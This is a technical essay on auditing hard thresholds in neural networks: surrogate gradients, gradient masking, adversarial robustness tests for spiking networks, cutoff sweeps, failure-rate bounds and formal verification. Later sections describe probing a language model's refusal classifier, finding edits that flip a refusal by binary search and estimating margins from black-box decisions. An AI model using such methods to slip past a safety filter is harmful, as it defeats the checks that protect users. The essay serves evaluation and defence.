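| 0 (straight-through) | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 34% | 66% |
| 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |

Switching off the second threshold would lower the output by 3, and switching off the first would lower it by 1, which matches the top row. But $a$ is much closer to its cutoff, so the bottom row better indicates which threshold is more likely to flip. The size of the effect and the likelihood of a flip are both useful to know, but a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell which one they measure.

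If the model's only threshold is at the end, the surrogate multiplies every input's credit by the same number, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. The choice of surrogate affects the ranking when signals pass through several thresholds.

### Missed failures

In a search for worst cases, the gradient only suggests which changes to try, and the auditor then runs the real model on the changed input. Attribution lacks this check. If the hard decision flips, the failure is real, whichever surrogate was used to find it. If the decision doesn't flip, there may be no failure nearby, or the gradient may have pointed the wrong way. A poor surrogate can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but not less robust.

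Researchers learned from work on image classifiers that gradient-based tests can mislead. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. By 2018, many proposed defences appeared to withstand gradient-based searches for such images. Some did so through gradient masking, in which the defence leaves the search without a useful gradient but the adversarial examples still exist.

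Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and by using better gradients they overcame six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, adds adversarial examples to the training data. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by about 3% of the brightness range.

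One of the seven, thermometer encoding, consists of hard thresholds. It compares each pixel's brightness with a ladder of cutoffs, so with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass and used a smooth ramp in the backward pass. These were the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the same limit on pixel changes:

| Training with thermometer encoding | Original test | Substitute backward pass |
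|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80% | 30% |

The encoding had made the adversarially trained network weaker, since adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy. The misleading gradient had harmed training as well as evaluation. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained on examples from the weaker original test, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

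"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" calls its technique backward pass differentiable approximation and describes the simplest form as the straight-through estimator. The technique makes the same substitution as hard-forward training, but the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The paper also tested the smooth function in both passes, as in soft-forward training, but this was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and didn't work at all against another defence.

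Randomness can mask gradients too. One defence silenced neurons at random, and its developers had tested it with the gradient from a single run, which reflects only one random pattern of silenced neurons. Averaging the gradient over ten runs helped an attack reduce the model's accuracy to 0%. Testing a gate that opens at random would require similar averaging.

### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

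- A test that changes the input once finds more failures than one that recomputes the gradient over many steps.
- A test without access to the network's internals finds more failures than one with full access.
- Random changes reveal failures that the gradient-based test missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't produce more failures.
- Some inputs survive even when the test may change them without limit.

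A network using thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its accuracy fell to 67% on images altered to fool a different network, but only to 80% in the original gradient-based test, which had full access to the network being tested.

Researchers later began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every form of masking, so passing it doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

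A network can both mask its gradients and be somewhat robust. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that both are likely when accuracy is high in tests with full access to the network and fair in tests without it. If accuracy is low in tests without full access, masking is the more likely explanation.

### Spiking networks and the choice of test surrogate

Every neuron in a spiking network applies a hard threshold, so a gradient-based test needs a surrogate gradient. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 classifiers on three image collections and found that test results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate, even for networks with adversarial training.

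Training is much less sensitive to this choice, as Zenke and Vogels' comparison showed. One likely reason is that weights adapt to the surrogate during training but stay fixed during a test. Another is that a test uses the gradient at the input, so the error signal has to pass back through every layer of thresholds. Van den Berghe and colleagues' updates became least reliable near the input.

A spiking network makes its decisions without using a surrogate, so a developer can release the network without saying which surrogate trained it. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) measures what difference this makes. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several surrogates and tested each version with six. The test changed each image once, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The table gives the share of images on which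 it succeeded in causing an error:

| Training surrogate | Same surrogate in the test | Least effective of six | Most effective of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 29% | 29% | 80% |
| Rectangle, width 1 | 52% | 27% | 80% |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 73% | 21% | 85% |
| Triangle | 36% | 26% | 80% |
| Arctangent | 67% | 26% | 82% |

The training surrogate was never the most effective, and for the first network it was the least effective. In every row, the most effective surrogate was a new one that the researchers fitted to each trained network. Disclosing the training surrogate would help others reproduce a test, but it wouldn't make the test reliable.

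Testing with many steps largely removed the difference between the surrogates for a network with ordinary training, where the training surrogate caused errors on 99.8% of images and the fitted one on 100%. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 28% and 62%. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered more for the network with a defence, and developers are most likely to advertise the robustness of networks of this kind.

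With smaller changes to the images, older methods sometimes found more failures than the fitted surrogate. But in one test on a spiking transformer for ImageNet, one of those older methods caused errors on only 3% of images, while the training surrogate caused errors on 99.9%. An auditor who relies on a single method could likewise pick one that misses most failures.

### Testing with many surrogates

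The usual remedy is an ensemble test, which tries many surrogates and counts an input as a failure if any of them leads to an error. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) used one because the researchers thought reusing the training surrogate could give a false sense of security. They made an ordinary network robust through adversarial training, removed 90% of its connections, converted it to a spiking network and trained it further. For comparison, they trained an equally sparse spiking network from scratch.

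Their ensemble had 19 members. Sixteen were piecewise linear, exponential and rectangular surrogates of different widths and heights. The others were the straight-through estimator, a method based on average firing rates, and one that replaced the neurons with rectifiers in the backward pass. These were the accuracies on CIFAR-10 in a one-step test with changes of up to 8 brightness levels:

| Backward pass in the test | Converted network | Trained from scratch |
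|---|---|---|
| No test (unaltered images) | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| Straight-through | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| Rectifiers | 70.8% | 80.7% |
| Training surrogate | 54.8% | 38.8% |
| Best single surrogate | 50.4% | 34.3% |
| All 19 | 41.1% | 27.8% |

The straight-through estimator makes both networks look almost immune, so its constant slope works as poorly for testing spiking networks as it did for training them. The rectifier method gives the wrong ranking, making the converted network look about 10 points less robust than the other. So a poor surrogate can spoil a comparison between two models even if the auditor tests both the same way.

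On the converted network, the ensemble also found failures on about 9% of images that the best single surrogate had missed. This means different surrogates work on different images, so using only the one that is best on average isn't enough.

The strongest multi-step ensemble test cut the converted network's accuracy to 21.1%, while a search that used no gradients left it at 36.3% after 5,000 tries per image. A test with full access to the network should reveal more failures than a search without gradients, and the ensemble test did. The one-step test with the training surrogate revealed fewer, leaving accuracy at 54.8%, and that comparison alone would have alerted an auditor to a problem.

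Schmolli and colleagues also found that going from 10 steps to 40 lowered accuracy from 27.9% to 25.4% in a network with 30% of its connections removed. They take this steady, slight decline as a sign that the gradients are usable. It also means that their main results, which used 10 steps, slightly overstate accuracy.

An ensemble includes only some of the possible surrogates, and one outside it might find more adversarial examples. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradient-based evaluation remains unreliable because the error signal vanishes as it passes back through the spikes. The paper proposes a surrogate that adapts its sharpness to the input.

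### Is any of the robustness real?

Some of the apparent robustness in spiking networks may be real rather than a result of masking. A neuron far from its cutoff needs a larger change to flip, so a network with wide margins should tolerate small changes to its input. But wide margins also weaken the surrogate gradient that a test relies on.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, deliberately train for wider margins. They use a triangular surrogate that is zero for potentials more than $\gamma$ from the cutoff. If the potentials, measured from the cutoff, follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that lies within the surrogate's range is

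$$\Omega = P(-\gamma < \mu + \sigma Z < \gamma),$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their training adds a penalty on $\Omega$. With $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, lowering the mean from −1 to −2 would reduce $\Omega$ from 48% to 16%. Fewer neurons would then be close to flipping, and fewer would pass any gradient back to the auditor.

In a multi-step test on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised an 11-layer network's accuracy from 0.9% to 20.6%. Jiang and colleagues give several reasons to think the improvement is real. It also appeared with adversarial examples made on a separate network, and the network trained with the penalty showed none of the five signs of masking. The most persuasive evidence comes from random noise, which involves no gradient. On CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes, strong noise cut accuracy from 72.8% to 24.7% in the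 comparison network, but only from 70.4% to 53.0% in the network trained with the penalty.

But random noise rarely hits the worst case, so we can't tell from this result how much of the 20-point gain is real. Jiang and colleagues' main tests used two kinds of backward pass, and the 20.6% comes from the more effective one. A larger ensemble might lower that figure further.

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, found robustness in networks that had no defence. Their 50-layer network kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a multi-step test, while the best defended network in their comparison kept 22.7%. The undefended network was much less accurate on unaltered images, at 73.3% against 92.7%. The defended network's figures came from an earlier paper, so the two tests may also have used different surrogates.

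They attribute the robustness to sparse gradients, meaning that many entries of the gradient are zero. One source of zeros is max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image and so passes the error signal to that value alone. Average pooling spreads the signal over the whole patch. Replacing max pooling with average pooling in an 18-layer network had these effects on CIFAR-10:

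| Pooling | Unaltered images | One-step test | Multi-step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 73.8% | 47.0% | 34.3% |
| Average | 75.8% | 45.7% | 25.7% |

Luu and Luu read this as a trade-off in which denser gradients help a network learn but make it more vulnerable. The swap may have made the network more sensitive to small changes. But it also gave the test a denser gradient, so the test may only have become better at finding failures that already existed.

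Luu and Luu checked for masking by measuring the size of the gradients at each stage, and found it stable. That rules out vanishing or exploding gradients, but a gradient of normal size can still point the wrong way, as Gygax and Zenke's sign flip showed. Luu and Luu say that masking may have influenced their benchmark results, and they call for stronger tests for networks with very sparse gradients. They report no tests that use other surrogates or no gradients at all, which could help show whether masking affected the results.

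The 2026 paper *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* has the same difficulty. Its training method reduced the number of neurons near their thresholds by 40% and improved robustness, but also made the gradients sparser. Together, these studies make it likely that wider margins bring some real robustness, but how much is uncertain because wider margins also weaken the usual gradient-based test.

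### Gates and refusal cutoffs in language models

These experiments used classifiers of images and event-camera recordings. They show how a surrogate can mislead an auditor, but they don't measure how large the effect would be in a language model, which probably depends on where the threshold is.

A refusal classifier at the end of a system is the easiest case. An auditor who can see its score, and not just its decision, can differentiate the score directly without a surrogate. The auditor should use the raw score, before a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Feng and colleagues' classifier gave unsafe prompts an average score of about −14. The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.0000008, so the probability is almost as flat there as a step function.

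A gate in the middle of a model is harder to audit because the gradient is usually not zero. Suppose the output is $x + 5H(x-1)$, where the first term bypasses the gate. At $x = 0.99$ the slope is 1, so an auditor would expect raising $x$ by 0.02 to raise the output by 0.02. The output rises by 5.02 instead, because the gate opens. The slope of 1 gives the auditor no reason to suspect this, as a slope of zero might have.

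The same thing happens with expert routing, where attribution based on the ordinary gradient leaves out the effect of switching experts. It also happens with JumpReLU autoencoders, where this attribution is zero for a feature just below its threshold.

An auditor could capture some of the missing effect by adding a surrogate gradient at the gate, but may have to invent the surrogate. Lee and colleagues chose their refusal cutoff by grid search, so there is no surrogate from training to reuse. With a single cutoff, a surrogate of the wrong height would give the path through the gate too much or too little weight relative to the paths around it. In a model with gates in every layer, these errors could build up as they do in spiking networks.

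Text adds a further problem because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Event-camera recordings with one bit per pixel have the same limitation, so the 2025 study of undisclosed surrogates checked promising pixels by flipping them and measuring the actual change in the loss. The equivalent check for a gate in a language model is to force it open and closed on the same input and compare the results with each surrogate's prediction.

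## Testing the deployed threshold directly

An auditor can find out what a threshold does by running the deployed model on many inputs and recording its scores and decisions. This takes only forward passes, so the auditor doesn't need gradients or knowledge of which surrogate was used in training. The main example is a refusal classifier with a cutoff of 0.4, but most of the tests also work for gates and spiking neurons.

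### Fixing the version

Before testing, the auditor should record the model version, its numerical precision, the software and hardware that run it, the exact cutoff, and whether a score equal to the cutoff counts as reaching it. Tiny numerical differences can flip a borderline decision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which in exact arithmetic never falls as $x$ rises. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15, but 0.93749994 for an input about 0.000003 larger. A unit that fires at scores of 0.9375 or above would therefore fire for the smaller input but not the larger one.

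The organisers of an annual contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks faced the same problem. A program that reports that a property fails must supply an input that violates it. Because programs round differently, a failure near the boundary may appear in one and not in another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers checked every such input with one fixed version of the software. An input whose output missed the condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points, but it didn't count as evidence that a rival program was wrong. Using one version makes the verdicts reproducible, although another version might give different ones. An auditor can likewise report borderline cases separately.

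### Logging scores and plotting margins

For every request, the auditor should log the score at full precision along with the decision. A score of 0.3996 printed as 0.40 would look like a refusal. The auditor can also check each decision by recomputing it from the score. A mismatch means the system applies some other rule, such as a second filter or a different cutoff. For a spiking neuron, the log should include the highest potential the neuron reached.

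The next step is to plot how many requests fall at each distance from the cutoff. Suppose that 120 of 10,000 requests score within 0.01 of it. If noise never moves a score by more than 0.01, it can flip at most those 120 decisions, or 1.2%. The number would probably be lower, because much of the noise would be too small to carry a score across the cutoff or would push it away. If the 120 scores are spread evenly within 0.01 of the cutoff and the noise is spread evenly between -0.01 and 0.01, about 30 decisions would flip.

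The auditor can estimate the noise by running the same requests several times, in different batches or on different machines, and comparing the scores. Later runs could still differ by more than the largest difference observed. If the model contains other hard gates or chooses between experts, a flip in one of those decisions could move the final score much further than rounding normally does.

When the noise follows a bell curve, a decision can flip at any margin, but large margins make this unlikely. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* gives the probability that a noisy neuron with potential $U$ and cutoff $c$ fires:

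$$P(\text{fires}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-U}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. With a potential of 0.8 and a cutoff of 1, the neuron fires in about 2% of trials if $\sigma$ is 0.1, and in about 38% at the paper's noise level, where $\sigma$ is about 0.63.

Dividing a margin by the standard deviation of the noise also allows rough comparisons between models, whose raw scales can differ widely. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much language models' internal numbers vary among texts of the same kind. The average variance was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

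### Sweeping the cutoff

If a classifier only decides whether to refuse, an auditor can recompute its decisions at other cutoffs from the logged scores, without rerunning the model. A gate inside the model takes more work because opening it changes the answer. The auditor has to run each input twice, once with the gate forced open and once with it forced closed, and can then pick the saved answer that matches each cutoff. This becomes impractical with many gates, since ten gates have 1,024 combinations of open and closed.

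In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker used saved answers in this way to test a gate that helps language models abstain when they don't know something. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions. Adding a steering vector to a model's internal state made it abstain more often. The abstentions replaced many uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when sampled again, but also some correct answers.

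The gate was meant to protect correct answers from steering. It computes a score from the model's internal state at the end of the question and allows steering only if the score exceeds a cutoff. Sadeghi and Becker defined the cutoff as a percentile of the scores for questions the model answers correctly. At the 90th percentile, about 10% of those questions would still trigger steering.

They set a test before running the experiment. Compared with steering on every question, the gate had to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lose at most half as many correct answers. With the original cutoff, only Qwen passed. In the table of the later sweep, each cell gives the share of extra abstentions kept, followed by the share of correct-answer losses that remained:

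| Cutoff percentile | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 91%, 63% | 95%, 64% | 98%, 100% |
| 80th | 86%, 59% | 97%, 57% | 98%, 100% |
| 85th | 79%, 54% | 92%, 43% (pass) | 98%, 80% |
| 90th | 70%, 41% | 86%, 36% (pass) | 98%, 80% |
| 95th | 61%, 22% | 81%, 36% (pass) | 92%, 80% |
| 97.5th | 54%, 19% | 59%, 29% | 87%, 60% |

Llama failed at every cutoff, because any cutoff low enough to keep 80% of the extra abstentions also lost too many correct answers. Qwen passed only from the 85th to the 95th percentile. These results depend on very few answers. Qwen lost 14 correct answers with steering on every question. The percentages imply that with the gate it lost 8 at the 80th percentile, where it failed, and 6 at the 85th, where it passed. Gemma lost only 5 correct answers with steering on every question, and the gate usually preserved just one of them.

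Whether the gate passed also depended on which score it used. A gate based on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer passed in Llama but failed in Qwen and Gemma.

A gate that failed the test could still be useful. Sadeghi and Becker also compared the gate with weaker steering on every question, at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. The gate produced more abstentions on uncertain errors in all three models. In Llama, it raised abstention by 29 percentage points, compared with 25 for the weaker steering. An auditor should therefore report the whole sweep and the number of answers behind each percentage. An auditor who uses the sweep to choose a cutoff needs new data to measure the error rate at that cutoff.

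### Changing inputs by finite steps

The single unit trained by hand earlier started with a weight of 0.8 and a cutoff of 1. With those values, it switches at an input of 1.25. An input of 1 gives a potential of 0.8. A test that raises the input by 0.1 would make the unit look insensitive, because the potential rises only to 0.88 and the output doesn't change. Raising the input by 0.3 instead would bring the potential to 1.04 and make the unit fire.

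The auditor should therefore try several step sizes. One method is to double the step until the decision flips, then repeatedly halve the interval where it flipped. Here, steps of 0.1 and 0.2 change nothing and a step of 0.4 makes the unit fire, so the decision flips somewhere between inputs of 1.2 and 1.4. Large steps can miss a failure, though. If a model fires only for inputs between 1.25 and 1.35, stepping from 1.2 to 1.4 shows no change.

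For some networks, a finite set of steps covers every possibility. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies classifiers in which every hidden neuron is a hard threshold. When a patch of a single colour $c$ covers part of an image, the score of neuron $k$ in the first layer is $m_k c + q_k$, where $m_k$ and $q_k$ are constants, so the neuron can switch only at $c = -q_k/m_k$. Later layers receive only the first layer's decisions, so they add no new switching points. The network's output is therefore constant between neighbouring switching points.

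With 1,000 neurons in the first layer, there are at most 1,000 switching points for each position of the patch. Testing every switching point and one colour in each gap, at most 2,001 colours, gives an exact answer. Goyal and Dutta's list contains the switching points and only one other colour, so it can miss a gap when some neurons switch off as $c$ rises. For an ordinary greyscale image, an auditor can try all 256 brightness levels. If each pixel in the patch can change independently, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means a proposed failure is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

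For text, an auditor should apply a fixed set of edits, such as rewording a request, translating it or adding a sentence, and log how far each edit moves the score. If rewording often moves the score by 0.03, the auditor should check requests within 0.03 of the cutoff, even if numerical noise never exceeds 0.01.

### Bounding the failure rate

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 independent requests from ordinary traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after $n$ tests with no failures is about $3/n$. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to about 0.21%.

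The bound applies only to requests like those sampled. It doesn't cover users who search for failures, or next year's traffic if people start asking different things. The tests must also be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 requests make 3,000 tests, but if rewordings of the same request tend to fail together, the evidence may be closer to that of 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. Even a failure rate of 0.1% can mean 1,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day.

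Rare kinds of request need their own sample. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about three harmful ones. If the system refuses all three, the test shows only that it misses less than about 63% of harmful requests. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmful requests, all refused.

The same calculation works for spiking networks with random firing. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) proposes formal proofs for medium-sized networks and repeated simulation for large ones, but leaves open how many simulations are enough. If each run either meets a requirement or violates it, 3,000 runs without a violation give the same 0.1% limit.

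### Turning a threshold into logic

Sampling can't rule out a rare failure, but exact verification can do so for every input in a chosen region. The easiest networks to verify are binarized ones, in which each neuron's output has only two possible values. Suppose a neuron has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and fires when

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1 \ge 0.$$

Since $-x_2$ equals $(1-x_2)-1$, the same rule can be written as

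$$x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_3 \ge 2.$$

The neuron therefore fires exactly when at least two of these statements are true: $x_1$ is 1, $x_2$ is 0, $x_3$ is 1. A program called a SAT solver can process this logical constraint. If the neuron fires and $x_1$ is 0, for example, the solver can derive that $x_2$ is 0 and $x_3$ is 1.

To verify a network, the auditor writes one such constraint for every neuron and adds a description of a failure, such as the output changing when at most three input bits are flipped. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions. Any solution it finds contains a failing input, which the auditor can confirm with a forward pass. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network has no such failure. The step function can be flat because the solver never uses its slope.

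*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that handles each threshold as a single constraint. Breaking thresholds into simpler logical clauses can produce millions of variables for a network of only a few hundred neurons. The benchmark included 125 questions for which no failing input exists. The solver proved this for all 125, and a separate program confirmed 124 of the proofs. The best earlier approach produced 77 confirmed proofs. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug that had made the new solver draw false conclusions.

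Most trained networks have at least one failing input, so the number of failing inputs can be more informative than whether any exist. Yang, Tan and colleagues obtained certified estimates of this number for 827 of 960 questions, to within a factor of 1.8 with at least 80% confidence. These estimates give every input in the region equal weight, so they don't predict how often users would encounter a failure.

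### A proof for the wrong network

A proof about a network with precise weights may not hold after rounding. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that adding bits doesn't always bring the rounded network closer to the original. Take a score of 5/16, or 0.3125, and a cutoff of 0.3:

| Bits after the binary point | Rounded score | Fires at a cutoff of 0.3? |
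|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 0.375 | Yes |
| No rounding | 0.3125 | Yes |

The version with two bits is wrong, while the less precise version with one bit is right.

Giacobbe and colleagues then tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons. They wrote its exact integer arithmetic as logical constraints, including each multiplication, rounding step and limit on a neuron's output. For each image, they asked whether changing every pixel by at most one or two brightness levels could make the network misclassify it. They compared the answers with those for the unrounded network on 244 images:

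| Bits | Proved robust before rounding, but not robust after | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 2.9% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 0.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 0.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

Most of the 25% at 6 bits seem to be images that the rounded network misclassified without any change to the pixels. Its ordinary accuracy was only 73.4%, so an accuracy test would have revealed the problem. The 8-bit network is a better example of a hidden failure, because its accuracy was 92.2%, close to the original's 94.7%. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10, so an auditor can't assume that a proof for one precision holds at a higher one.

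Rounding can also affect properties that accuracy doesn't measure. Giacobbe and colleagues compared a network's predicted mathematics scores for pairs of imaginary students who were identical except for gender. The largest possible difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, although the average prediction error barely changed.

### What size of network can be verified

Exact methods for binarized networks now handle hundreds to thousands of neurons, depending on the network and the question. Verifying rounded networks is also hard in theory. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer prove that the problem is NP-complete when the precision is fixed, just as it is NP-complete for networks with exact arithmetic. They also explain that the hardness result in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks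 (Technical Report)* (2020) relied on a richer language for stating the property, one that can refer to individual bits, so it doesn't show that rounding itself makes verification harder, although it is often cited for that claim.

Other verifiers handle larger networks by calculating limits on each layer's values and, when those limits are too loose, splitting the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues describe contest problems that include binarized traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. The problems cover changes to particular images, not every possible image. The contest's vision transformers had only two or three layers and were far smaller than a large language model. Eight of the 13 competing programs, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or did not supply a required failing input.

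Most of these tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact. According to Manino and colleagues, rounding errors in ordinary software are large enough to invalidate many of the resulting proofs. They tested eight programs that analyse the actual code instead, using 912 examples with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the programs gave correct verdicts for 11% of the examples, wrong ones for 3%, and no usable verdict for the rest.

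Bounding how far rounding can move the output takes less computation. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, replace each rounding step with a band guaranteed to contain its result, then track these bands through the network. If rounding can move a score by at most 0.02, and the original score is always at least 0.05 from the cutoff in the region under study, no decision in that region can flip. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their more precise version gave bounds 70–85% narrower than an earlier method's for the two smallest regions tested, but the earlier method was better for larger regions. When a bound is too wide to rule out a flip, the decision may still be safe.

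Spiking networks add another difficulty because each neuron's potential carries over from one moment to the next. If each of ten neurons has 100 possible potentials, the network has $10^{20}$ joint states. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) identifies this explosion in the number of states as a shared limitation of earlier methods.

Nobody can yet verify a large language model in this way, but a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state is easy to check by itself. If the classifier's raw score is $w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the internal state, a change to $h$ can flip the decision only if it is at least as long as the margin divided by the length of $w$. With a margin of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 2, that distance is 0.25. The proof covers only the classifier, because the auditor still doesn't know which changes in wording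 would move $h$ that far.

### Auditing with decisions but no scores

An outside auditor often sees only whether the system refused. The auditor can still use the failure-rate bound, which requires only decisions and a judgement of whether each was right. They can't plot the margins or sweep the cutoff, but they can estimate how close particular requests are to the boundary.

If the system's decisions on the same request vary, the auditor can send that request many times. A request that the system refuses in half the trials is at the boundary. If bell-curve noise in the score causes the variation, a refusal rate of 16% puts the request about one standard deviation below the cutoff. In a chatbot, random sampling of words may cause the variation instead, and then the refusal rate itself is worth reporting.

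If repeating a request always produces the same decision, the auditor can start with one request that the system answers and another that it refuses, and turn the first into the second through a series of small edits. With 64 edits, a binary search finds an edit that flips the decision in six more queries. The number of edits needed to reach that flip is a rough substitute for the margin, although it depends on the edits and their order, and the series may contain other flips.

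The auditor can't control which version of the system is running, but can check for changes by regularly resending the same set of requests. If an update flips 1% of decisions, a random set of 300 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose decision flipped. Pairs of requests just either side of the cutoff are especially useful, because even a small shift in the cutoff may change one of the decisions. None of these methods measures the share of all requests that lie close to the cutoff, so an auditor who needs that figure has to ask the developer for the scores.
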